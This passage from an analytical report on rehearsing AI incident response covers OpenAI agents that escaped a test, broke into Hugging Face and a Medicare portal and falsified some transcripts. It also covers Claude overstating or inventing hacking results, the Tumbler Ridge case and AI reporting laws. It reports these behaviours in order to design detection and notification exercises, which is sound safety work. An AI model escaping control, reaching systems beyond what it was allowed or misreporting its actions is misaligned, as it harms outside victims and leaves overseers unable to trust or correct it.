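|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
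| Takeover of OpenAI's internal server | 26 June | 5 July | 6 July (the software's maker) | August | 9 days | 1 day |
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 9 days | Less than 1 day |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| German wiki | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September | Unknown | Unknown |
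| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI notified Hugging Face promptly, on the day it found the credentials, but the notification lag was short partly because OpenAI recognized the incident late. By the time it was notified, Hugging Face had known about the attack for about a week and had already shut the agents out. A company could shorten its notification lag by being slow to conclude that an incident had occurred, so notification lag has to be read together with recognition lag.

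The date of recognition also depends on whose recognition counts. For the takeover of the internal server, the table uses 5 July, when responders found the intruder. If it used 27 June, when the staff on call worked out that agents were misusing the server, the detection lag would fall from nine days to about one and the notification lag would rise from one day to nine. Designers of an exercise can avoid some of this ambiguity by deciding beforehand who must understand what for the incident to count as recognised.

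### Whether these cases say anything about ordinary operation

These incidents arguably happened in unusual conditions. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what its models could do, and some of the test's tasks turned out to be impossible, so the agents looked for other ways to pass. OpenAI calls the breach an outlier that required a rare combination of events. It also reports that the instructions and software around its released products can reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

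This is a good objection to using the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face to estimate how often customers' agents will escape in ChatGPT. But a hundredfold reduction, applied to the same batch of tests, would still leave about seven agents. That calculation is very rough, because many of the agents joined in after reading one another's messages, and OpenAI was measuring a somewhat different behaviour. The released products also run far more often than the tests do. OpenAI monitors agents there too, but its *Misalignment monitoring* guide warns customers that the monitoring can miss problems.

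The conditions were probably not very rare, either. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, so agents must often have faced a task that they could not complete. The Medicare agent was looking up medical spending, not taking a hacking test. Thezvi, a newsletter on AI, quotes OpenAI as saying that during "limited, monitored internal use" another model showed unwanted behaviour that the company's earlier evaluations had not captured.

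More importantly, an incident exercise tests the staff, and the staff in these cases were working under ordinary conditions. OpenAI describes the July tests as routine. AI developers run tests with reduced safeguards as part of their normal work, and the people on call deal with the resulting alerts. If they dismissed a real escape because it came from a test, they could do so again. A separate exercise would be needed to test how well the company would notice an escape by a customer's agent, because different monitoring applies there and different people see the alerts.

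### What an escape exercise has to test

The failure of 27 June would be fairly easy to stage. The organisers could give on-call staff an alert that the staff can trace to an approved test, with evidence a little further down that the agents have gone beyond it. The organisers would then watch whether anyone stops the run or tells a manager, and whether the manager learns that the agents went beyond the test.

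To test whether a company can recognise its own agents in an outsider's report, the organisers could circulate an invented disclosure like the one Hugging Face published on 16 July and place matching traces in the company's records. They should not tell anyone to look for a connection. The exercise would have to include both the people who follow security news and the people who know which tests ran at the weekend, since neither group could make the connection alone. Some of the disclosures should have no match, because otherwise the company might do well by searching its records after every breach in the news, which it would soon stop doing in real life.

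The staff would then need to reconstruct what the agents had done. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. The first models it tried refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers. An exercise would have uncovered this problem before a real attack.

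The records may also be misleading. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that reach its automated graders and monitors, so the two findings may concern different records. Either way, responders in an exercise should have to work with a realistic volume of logs and a few false entries. They should be able to pass without reconstructing everything, because the victim first needs to know which of its systems the agents reached and whether they are still there.

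Finding the right person to tell can be hard. OpenAI was already in touch with Hugging Face, which was eager for information, but in other cases it is not obvious who the victim is. The same agents broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was running on Modal's computers. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief as saying that Modal's own platform was not compromised. A developer would have to decide whether to write to the cloud company, its customer or both. The evaluators should stop the clock when someone who can act confirms that the message has arrived. In the Medicare case, this rule would have added at least a day and a half to OpenAI's time.

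Finally, the exercise has to make staff decide whether to notify before they know the cause. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. If the organisers reveal the cause after an hour, staff lose nothing by waiting for it. The organisers should withhold it until well after the message ought to have gone out, and accept a message in which the company states plainly what it does not yet know. Such a message may contain errors, and the company's lawyers may dislike it, but it can help the investigation. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it had found some credentials and did not yet know that its agents were behind the breach. It learned this partly from Hugging Face's reply.

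## Misuse by users: a hacking campaign and a school shooting

Developers have to judge whether a user is dangerous mostly from what the user types, and most people whose conversations look alarming are harmless. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described a case in which the response fell short. Hackers had launched a campaign against about thirty organisations before Anthropic noticed them. OpenAI noticed a troubling user and closed the account but did not tell the police, and eight months later the user killed eight people.

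### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labelled GTG-1002. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

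Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The company doesn't say whether an automated alert or an analyst caught it. It also doesn't say when the campaign began, so the detection lag is unknown. But it acknowledges that the group went unnoticed long enough to get the campaign started.

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic closed accounts as it found them, which stops some of the harm at once but may alert hackers who still have other accounts. It also told affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. Anthropic informed the public on 13 November, about two months after detecting the campaign. It gives no dates for the individual notices, so a victim may have heard on the first day or the tenth. It is also unclear whether Anthropic told all the targets or only those the hackers had got into.

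The investigators probably spent some of the ten days working out which intrusions were real. Claude often overstated its results to the hackers and occasionally invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the investigators couldn't rely on the records without checking them. But a target could have searched its own systems for an intruder as soon as somebody warned it. In an exercise, the planted records should include some false claims of success, so that staff have to decide whether to warn an organisation that the hackers may never have reached.

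Anthropic's account is weak evidence. It names no victims and omits the technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other security teams would need to look for the same intruders. It does not show how the company arrived at the figure of 80 to 90 percent or why it attributes the campaign to China. Some of these omissions may be justified, since victims often want privacy and hackers can learn from what a company discloses. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, because a model that can do most of a hacking team's work sounds impressive, and the company recommends AI for defence.

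These doubts matter little for designing an exercise. The important claim is that the campaign was under way before Anthropic's monitoring caught it, and the company has little reason to invent that. Anthropic has since improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and is prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

To test such a system, the organisers would have to simulate a whole campaign rather than one shocking request. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a single message may seem harmless while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse. The organisers should therefore spread the simulated activity over several accounts and days, and start timing at the first request, not the first alert. They also need to set an end date in advance, because staff may never notice the activity.

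### The account in British Columbia

On 10 February 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother, then killed five children and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She was found dead at the school, apparently by suicide. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, includes the case, as *Incident 1375*, because OpenAI had reviewed her conversations the previous year.

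In June 2025, she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. Roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a statement by a law firm critical of OpenAI. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a staff debate about whether the threat was real. Some wanted to tell the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI closed the account that month.

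OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that a user's activity had to indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" to justify a referral to the police. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI has also said that, in general, it avoids referring users too readily because it wants to protect their privacy and worries about the distress that police can cause a young person by turning up unannounced.

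The attack came eight months later, so the judgement that it was not imminent was in one sense correct. But the delay is a better argument against the criterion than for the decision, because it would have given the police time to investigate. It is difficult for outsiders to assess the decision much further. When BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* appeared, shortly after the letter, OpenAI had not shared the conversations with the public or the Canadian government.

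Whether a threat is credible also depends on facts that an AI company doesn't have. Local police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over concerns about her mental health, and had temporarily removed firearms. OpenAI's reviewers presumably did not know this, and the police did not know about the conversations. Together, the two would have been more worrying than either alone. But the police already had reason to be concerned about her, so a referral might not have changed what they did.

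### What the authorities said, and what OpenAI changed

Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed OpenAI had contacted them after the shooting. OpenAI also met provincial officials the day after the attack, at a meeting arranged before it, and the province complained that the company did not mention its concerns about the account. OpenAI may not yet have connected the suspect with the account, or its staff at the meeting may not have known about the account.

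Evan Solomon, the minister who received O'Leary's letter, had summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa two days earlier. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes him as saying "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". The justice minister threatened legislation. Solomon responded to the letter by saying he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out its commitments. Canada's AI safety institute later obtained access to OpenAI's protocols, and the province's chief coroner ordered an inquest. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town.

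Seven families sued OpenAI that month, and British Columbia sued in September. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province filed its suit in California. The central question is whether OpenAI had a duty to warn the police. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company and that all the claims are untested.

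OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria by the time O'Leary wrote her letter. It had begun working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months" earlier. The company will now consider a referral even if a user has not revealed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help it assess difficult cases. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new protocol if it discovered the account today.

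OpenAI's April 2026 description still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, so the main change is in how much evidence the company needs to conclude that such a risk exists. That is hard for outsiders to observe, and Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised OpenAI for revealing so little about how its system works. O'Leary's assurance about this account is also hard to test, since everyone at the company now knows how the case ended. To test it, reviewers would have to assess an equally ambiguous invented account without knowing the outcome.

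OpenAI has since released one figure, more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no breakdown by country or outcome. The number could reflect a lower threshold for referral, better detection or more users. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. The company has not committed to including the number of mistaken referrals.

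### Why a detection score would have passed OpenAI

If the June 2025 account had been a planted case in an exercise that scored only detection, OpenAI would have done very well. Its monitoring flagged the account, its reviewers saw that the conversations were serious, and some of them argued for calling the police. The evaluation would have ended before the company's leaders made their decision, so that decision would not have affected the score.

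Adding a point for containment would not have helped much. OpenAI closed the account, but Van Rootselaar had a second one, which the company discovered only after her name became public. An evaluator who awarded the point when the first account closed would have missed the second. To test for this, the organisers could have the simulated user come back under another name a few days later.

Even an exercise that included the leaders' decision would have recorded a pass if the organisers had used OpenAI's own threshold to determine the right answer and the leaders had applied it correctly. The organisers therefore need a judgement from outside the company. Before the exercise, they could show the invented files to police officers and threat-assessment specialists and ask which ones they would want to receive. If staff follow the company's rule and withhold a file that the outsiders wanted,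 the fault is probably in the rule.

The leaders also have to take part in the exercise. In June 2025, the reviewers raised the matter with people who had the authority to act, so an exercise in which a facilitator played the leaders would not have tested their decision, which was the one that mattered.

Anthropic's case would have produced nearly the opposite result. The company noticed the hackers only after they had launched their campaign, but it then told the authorities and at least some of the victims. This doesn't show that Anthropic would have called the police about the user in British Columbia. The hackers had already committed crimes against identifiable organisations, and few people would defend their privacy, whereas OpenAI had to decide about someone who, as far as it knew, had only written about violence. A company therefore needs to rehearse both situations. For the hacking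 campaign, the organisers should plant activity and see whether the monitoring finds it. For the violent user, they can make the alert easy to find and concentrate on what happens next.

### The dispute over lower thresholds

The argument for referring more users to the police is that an AI company may have the only warning of an attack, and the police are better able to investigate it. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national standard for reporting problematic interactions, and said that OpenAI would help the province advocate for one. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reports that the federal government also asked OpenAI to review cases it had previously flagged.

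Several Canadian academics are more cautious. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor and report on their emails, and that he sees no significant difference between that and a chatbot. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, worries that mandatory reporting would add to the surveillance problems already caused by companies holding so much sensitive information. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the same university, expects more mistaken reports. He cites automated reporting of child sexual abuse images, which led to parents being reported for photographing their own child in the bath.

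OpenAI passed information about a farmer in Brazil to the FBI, which forwarded it to the Brazilian authorities. They accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. Rijo reports that they held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach the boy. The referral may have saved the child's life. But the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators saw only one side of the conversation. An evaluator should therefore check what a referral contains as well as when it arrives.

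The number of harmless people a lower threshold would affect depends on the base rate, the share of flagged users who will attack someone. Nobody knows this share, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose an AI company's monitoring flags 100,000 accounts in a year for violent content, and 20 of them belong to people who will attempt a serious attack. Under a strict rule, reviewers refer half of the attackers and 0.2 percent of the harmless users. Under a looser rule, they refer 80 percent of the attackers and 2 percent of the harmless users.

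| Invented example | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers referred, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Harmless users referred, out of 99,980 | About 200 | About 2,000 |
| Total referrals | About 210 | About 2,016 |
| Share of referrals that concern a future attacker | 4.8% | 0.8% |

The last row follows from the formula for the share of referrals that concern an attacker, *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of attackers whom reviewers refer and *f* is the share of harmless users whom they refer. Because *b* is only 0.0002, even a small *f* produces far more mistaken referrals than correct ones.

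The looser rule identifies six more attackers and exposes about 1,800 more harmless people to the police, or 300 for each additional attacker. A referral does not always prevent an attack. Some people would still think the looser rule well worth it, given what happened in Tumbler Ridge, but others would not, particularly if a referral could lead to weeks in custody instead of a short conversation with a local officer. Whether it is worth it also depends heavily on the base rate. If only 2 of the 100,000 users were future attackers and the other percentages stayed the same, the looser rule would expose about 3,000 harmless people for each additional attacker.

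Besides changing the threshold, a company can train its reviewers better. If they could still identify 16 of the 20 attackers while referring only 0.5 percent of the harmless users, mistaken referrals would fall from about 2,000 to 500, which people on both sides of the dispute should welcome. But the company can tell whether its reviewers have improved only if it tests them on harmless cases too.

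### Harmless decoys

If an exercise contained only dangerous users, a company could get a perfect score by reporting all 100,000 accounts to the police, and the looser rule in the example would beat the strict one. The organisers therefore need to plant decoys, which are invented cases that look worrying but are harmless. A decoy might be a novelist writing a scene about a shooting, an employee who is furious with his manager but doesn't intend to hurt him, or, in the hacking scenario, a security firm testing a client's network with permission.

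The exercise needs harmless decoys as well as the ordinary queue because the organisers do not know which real users are harmless, so they cannot tell when a reviewer has misjudged one. They know whether a decoy is harmless because they wrote it. Using decoys also avoids sending the police to a real person by mistake, provided that the control team stops the message before it leaves the company.

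The decoys have to be difficult. Reviewers who refer 2 percent of ordinary harmless users, as under the looser rule, would have about a two in three chance of judging all twenty typical decoys correctly. They would appear to have excellent judgement, but would refer 2,000 harmless people in a year. Harder decoys reveal more mistakes, but the organisers can then no longer use the results to estimate how often reviewers refer ordinary users.

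Writing the cases in pairs is one way to make an exercise difficult. Two users might express the same anger at a former employer in almost the same words, but one of them also asks when the building is least guarded. If staff refer both, they may be reacting to the tone rather than to evidence of a plan. If they refer neither, their threshold may be too high, or they may have stopped reading before the question about the guards.

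Decoys could also make staff too reluctant to report users. A reviewer embarrassed by having reported a novelist's draft to the simulated police may hesitate to report the next real threat, so the scoring should allow for reasonable false alarms. The organisers can reduce this risk by asking the outside specialists to judge the decoys as well, before the exercise begins, and counting a referral as correct if the specialists would have wanted to receive it.

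## The reporting duties an exercise would need

An exercise can test notification only if the organisers have decided whom the staff should tell, and by when. For a dangerous user, the organisers can ask the police what they would expect. For other incidents, the obvious standard is the law. Three sets of rules matter most to large AI developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act with its Code of Practice. All three include deadlines that an evaluator could check. But the two American laws define a reportable incident so narrowly that they would probably not have required a company to report the Hugging Face breach, and almost certainly not the Medicare breach or the hacking campaign that Anthropic found.

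### Definitions and deadlines

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have begun to. They must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
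- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A company loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

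If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to the Office of Emergency Services needs only the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model. The company can amend the report later.

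New York copied California's definition almost word for word but chose a shorter deadline. The amended text on the New York State Senate's website gives a company 72 hours to report to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so it did not apply to any of the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

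In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The Code of Practice published by the European Commission (2025) sets the deadline in days, depending on the harm. The Code binds only the companies that sign it, but other companies must still show that they comply with the Act.

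| Rule | What is reportable | Who must be told | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of the incident | 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Determination that it happened, or knowledge of facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
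| Both states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Discovery of the danger | 24 hours |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | As above | As above | 5 days |
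| EU Code | Death of a person | As above | As above | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | As above | As above | 15 days |

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty, in Article 73, for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or medicine. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives its deadlines as 15, 10 and 2 days. These are similar to the Code's deadlines, but they apply to different products and include no five-day category for cyberattacks. Staff who had learned the wrong list could miss a deadline.

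When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose that on Monday an engineer finds good evidence that a model has escaped and injured someone, and the incident team confirms it on Friday. New York's 72 hours could run out on Thursday, while California's 15 days might start only on Friday. A company that is slow to reach conclusions therefore gets more time in California, whereas New York's "reasonable belief" trigger limits this. The provisions do not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, so exercise organisers should note both when anyone first had enough evidence to suspect a reportable incident and when the company decided that it had one.

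An exercise that lasts a day or two can test the 24-hour deadline in real time, but not a 15-day deadline. For the longer deadline, the organisers could ask staff to submit whatever report they can when the exercise ends, and check whether it contains the few facts California requires.

### The real incidents under these definitions

The next table applies the definitions to three incidents, ignoring the dates on which the laws took effect.

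| Incident | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Probably not reportable, though the deception clause is arguable | Probably reportable within 5 days |
| Medicare portal | Not reportable | Doubtful, but within 5 days if the breach was serious |
| GTG-1002 hacking campaign | Not reportable | Probably reportable within 5 days |

OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face without human direction. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions both kinds of conduct. But the attack injured nobody, and nothing suggests that it caused a billion dollars of damage. The clause on deception could still apply, because it is the only one that does not require harm.

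The Institute for Law & AI concluded that it was "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois. METR's investigators found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, which a lawyer could call a deceptive technique against the developer. The exception for evaluations might not apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. But the falsification was on a small scale, leaving a test environment is not obviously deceptive, and it is hard to say how much any of this increased the risk of a catastrophe.

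California's officials were more definite. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke sixteen days before OpenAI published its detailed account, and before METR's finding about the transcripts, so his office may have known little about the possible deception.

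The breach fits the EU Code better, since the Code names cyberattacks as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. But a company could still argue that it had no duty to report. The Code adopts the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires harm to people, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations. If the Act's definition prevails, as the Code's glossary provides, a cyberattack that caused none of these might not qualify. How far the rules cover a model that a company is still testing is also uncertain. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) describe the EU's rules on internal use as less clear-cut than the American ones, though they think several provisions of the Code apply to it. According to KQED, OpenAI said that the models included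 GPT-5.6 Sol as well as a pre-release model, which weakens the argument that only an unreleased model was involved.

OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach promptly, announcing it on 21 July, the day after recognising it. Counting from 20 July, New York's deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the Code's on 25 July and California's on 4 August. The weakness of the American laws is that they probably left OpenAI to decide whether to disclose.

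The Medicare breach is further from the American definitions. An agent obtained data that it should not have seen but hurt nobody, and the public accounts do not describe any deception of OpenAI. Under the Code, the duty to report would depend on whether the breach was serious, which is doubtful given that Australia's deputy prime minister played down the sensitivity of the information. If it was serious, OpenAI had to report it by 17 August at the latest, 24 days before it emailed Services Australia.

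But that report would have gone to Brussels, and the reporting duties in the table do not require a company to tell the victim. The UK government's *Incident reporting*, a paper on a cybersecurity bill, describes a similar gap in British rules, which do not require organisations to inform customers probably affected by an incident. An evaluator who judged only by the law could give full marks to a company that sent a perfect report to the AI Office and nothing to the Australian victim. The organisers should therefore score the message to the victim separately.

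In the 2025 hacking campaign, the group GTG-1002 used Anthropic's model, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It is therefore hard to say the attacks had no meaningful human oversight, and the damage was apparently far below California's threshold anyway. The Code doesn't require that human oversight be absent, so a developer must report a cyberattack that its model helped a person commit. Anthropic's investigation took ten days, so the five-day deadline would probably have fallen halfway through, before the company knew which intrusions were real.

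None of these rules would have required OpenAI to warn the police about the user in British Columbia. The 24-hour rule applies only once there is a critical safety incident, and a user's violent messages are not one, even if the user may be planning a shooting. The Code's ten-day deadline starts to run only once the model's involvement has led to a death. For misuse of this kind, the judgement of outside specialists remains the better standard.

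### Whether anyone filed a report

It is hard to tell from public documents whether companies have reported incidents. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary, but the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Snow's statement implies that the state did not expect a report on the Hugging Face breach, though OpenAI could have sent one voluntarily. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it reported either of its breaches to the AI Office. Anthropic's account of the hacking campaign mentions coordination with authorities but no report to the AI Office. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*,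 the Commission released its template for such incidents only on 4 November 2025, nine days before Anthropic made the campaign public.

California later learned much more by investigating, according to its attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that he alleges OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators of more than 80. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. Bonta based the suit on public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He did not rely on SB 53's reporting duty. This is consistent with Snow's view of the law but is only weak evidence for it, because prosecutors choose the claims they find easiest to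 prove. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that the suit singled it out for a problem at every major AI lab.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August, after the breach had fallen outside SB 53's disclosure rules, OpenAI itself asked for the law to be made stricter. The request may be right even though stricter rules would also burden OpenAI's competitors.

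### A stress test of the criteria

Gomez and colleagues examined the weaknesses of reporting criteria before the Hugging Face breach, using the laws as they stood in April 2026. They narrowed 27 considerations, taken from AI rules and from fields such as public health and finance, to their eight criteria and arranged these as a flowchart. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, and whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones. For each of their ten incidents, they asked whether the flowchart would have triggered a response, at which step, and on what evidence at the time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change. The results were "escalate" for five incidents, "alert" for two, which means sharing information or offering support, and "discard" for three.

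The method resembles a tabletop exercise. The researchers started from a description of each incident, so they tested whether the criteria work once someone knows the facts. They also assessed their own flowchart rather than the laws, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently. Their criticisms of the laws are based on the texts, so a reader can check them without relying on the ten results.

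Their first criticism is that SB 53 and the AI Act usually don't require a company to report anything until harm has occurred. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer can see the theft but not what the thieves do afterwards, so it may never learn that the theft has become reportable. Gomez and colleagues understate the problem in California. They quote SB 53 as covering thefts of weights that lead to death, injury or property damage, but FindLaw's copy of the state's Labor Code shows that this wording comes from the law's section on whistleblowers. The reporting duty covers only death and bodily injury. If a thief used stolen weights to destroy a company's records, the developer would not have to report it unless the damage was catastrophic.

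Gomez and colleagues also object that the laws assess incidents one at a time. EU rules for banks and other financial firms require them to add together related computer failures with the same root cause. The AI Code lets a company put several similar serious incidents in one report, but has no rule for treating several minor ones together as a serious one. Each of OpenAI's 80 or so incidents might have seemed too small to report, but a regulator who saw them together would have recognised a company that repeatedly lost control of its agents. The organisers of an exercise could test whether anyone connects related incidents by planting three small escapes with the same cause on different teams.

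Some thresholds are also hard for staff to apply. Before reporting an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, a company would have to work out which obligations exist and what counts as breaching them, which a reviewer on a night shift can hardly do. California's threshold of 50 people is much clearer, but it excludes almost all incidents. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's financial rules, which use measurable thresholds such as an effect on more than 10 percent of users or a disruption longer than 24 hours.

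Their final criticism concerns harms with no clear beginning or end, such as the effect of chatbots on users with delusions. They suggest that companies measure how common such harms are and report abnormal increases. An incident exercise would test this poorly, since it simulates an event that starts at a particular time. A company would do better to check its statistics regularly.

### Near misses and early reports

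The laws give little attention to near misses, and the Frontier Model Forum thinks near misses should mostly stay outside formal reporting. It wants companies to help write precise definitions tied to concrete thresholds or kinds of harm, because vague definitions lead companies to report different things. It also says that voluntary sharing should not trigger a duty to report, since companies would then share less. Under the Code, a near miss does not by itself trigger any of the deadlines in the table, but a company reporting a serious incident must include any related pattern of near misses. Near misses are also among the Code's grounds for updating a model's risk report, which the AI Office then receives.

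Whether broad duties would bury the important reports, as the Forum worries, depends heavily on the kind of incident. If OpenAI's 80 or so escapes fall within the year or so that the company has been reviewing, reporting every one would have meant one or two reports a week, which a small office could read. Misuse is different because filters flag so many harmless users. A sensible law could therefore require companies to report every escape that reaches an outside system, even if it does no damage, but require only statistics on suspicious users.

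Such a rule would resemble one in public health. Governments must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, without waiting to see how many people die. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar list for AI: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. They argue that reporting before harm is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and its effects. The Hugging Face breach seems to have met the third trigger, loss of control. It is less clear that it met all the conditions for reporting before harm, because most of the damage was reversible, but nobody could have known this on the first day.

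The Frontier Model Forum also objects to short deadlines. It argues that if a deadline assumes a company has already analysed the root cause or the full impact, the company will either send an unreliable report or face an unrealistic burden. This is a good argument against requiring a complete report in three days, but a much weaker one against requiring a provisional report. The Code already allows the root cause analysis to follow an initial report that covers the dates, the harm, the model involved and the response. If a company does not know one of the required facts, it says so in the report. It then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

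Other EU cybersecurity rules go further by requiring manufacturers of digital products to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about certain serious incidents, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month after that, according to Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws*. The early warning only has to alert the authorities, so the company can report quickly without sacrificing accuracy.

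Early reports matter mainly because the recipient may be able to help. The UK government complains that under its current rules, organisations report to a regulator within 72 hours and only then does the regulator tell the country's cybersecurity centre, which delays the centre's assistance. Evidence can also disappear, and a short deadline gives companies a reason to start saving it. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that information from the period before an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a company learns of it.

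Early reports have drawbacks. In the hacking campaign, Claude sometimes claimed successes it had not achieved, so a report on the first day might have named organisations that the hackers never entered. Investigators then lose time, and companies may have to explain a breach that did not happen. Officials who receive many such reports could also start to ignore them, as tired reviewers do with alerts. These risks seem acceptable for escapes and confirmed hacking, where a false report mainly creates extra work, but they are much more serious when a report to the police names a person.

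Exercises could help settle the disagreement. Staff at several companies could file provisional reports during exercises, and the organisers, who would know what had happened in each scenario, could count the errors. They could also ask officials whether the reports contained enough to act on. If most one-day reports were useless, the Forum would have a better case for longer deadlines.

### A duty to rehearse

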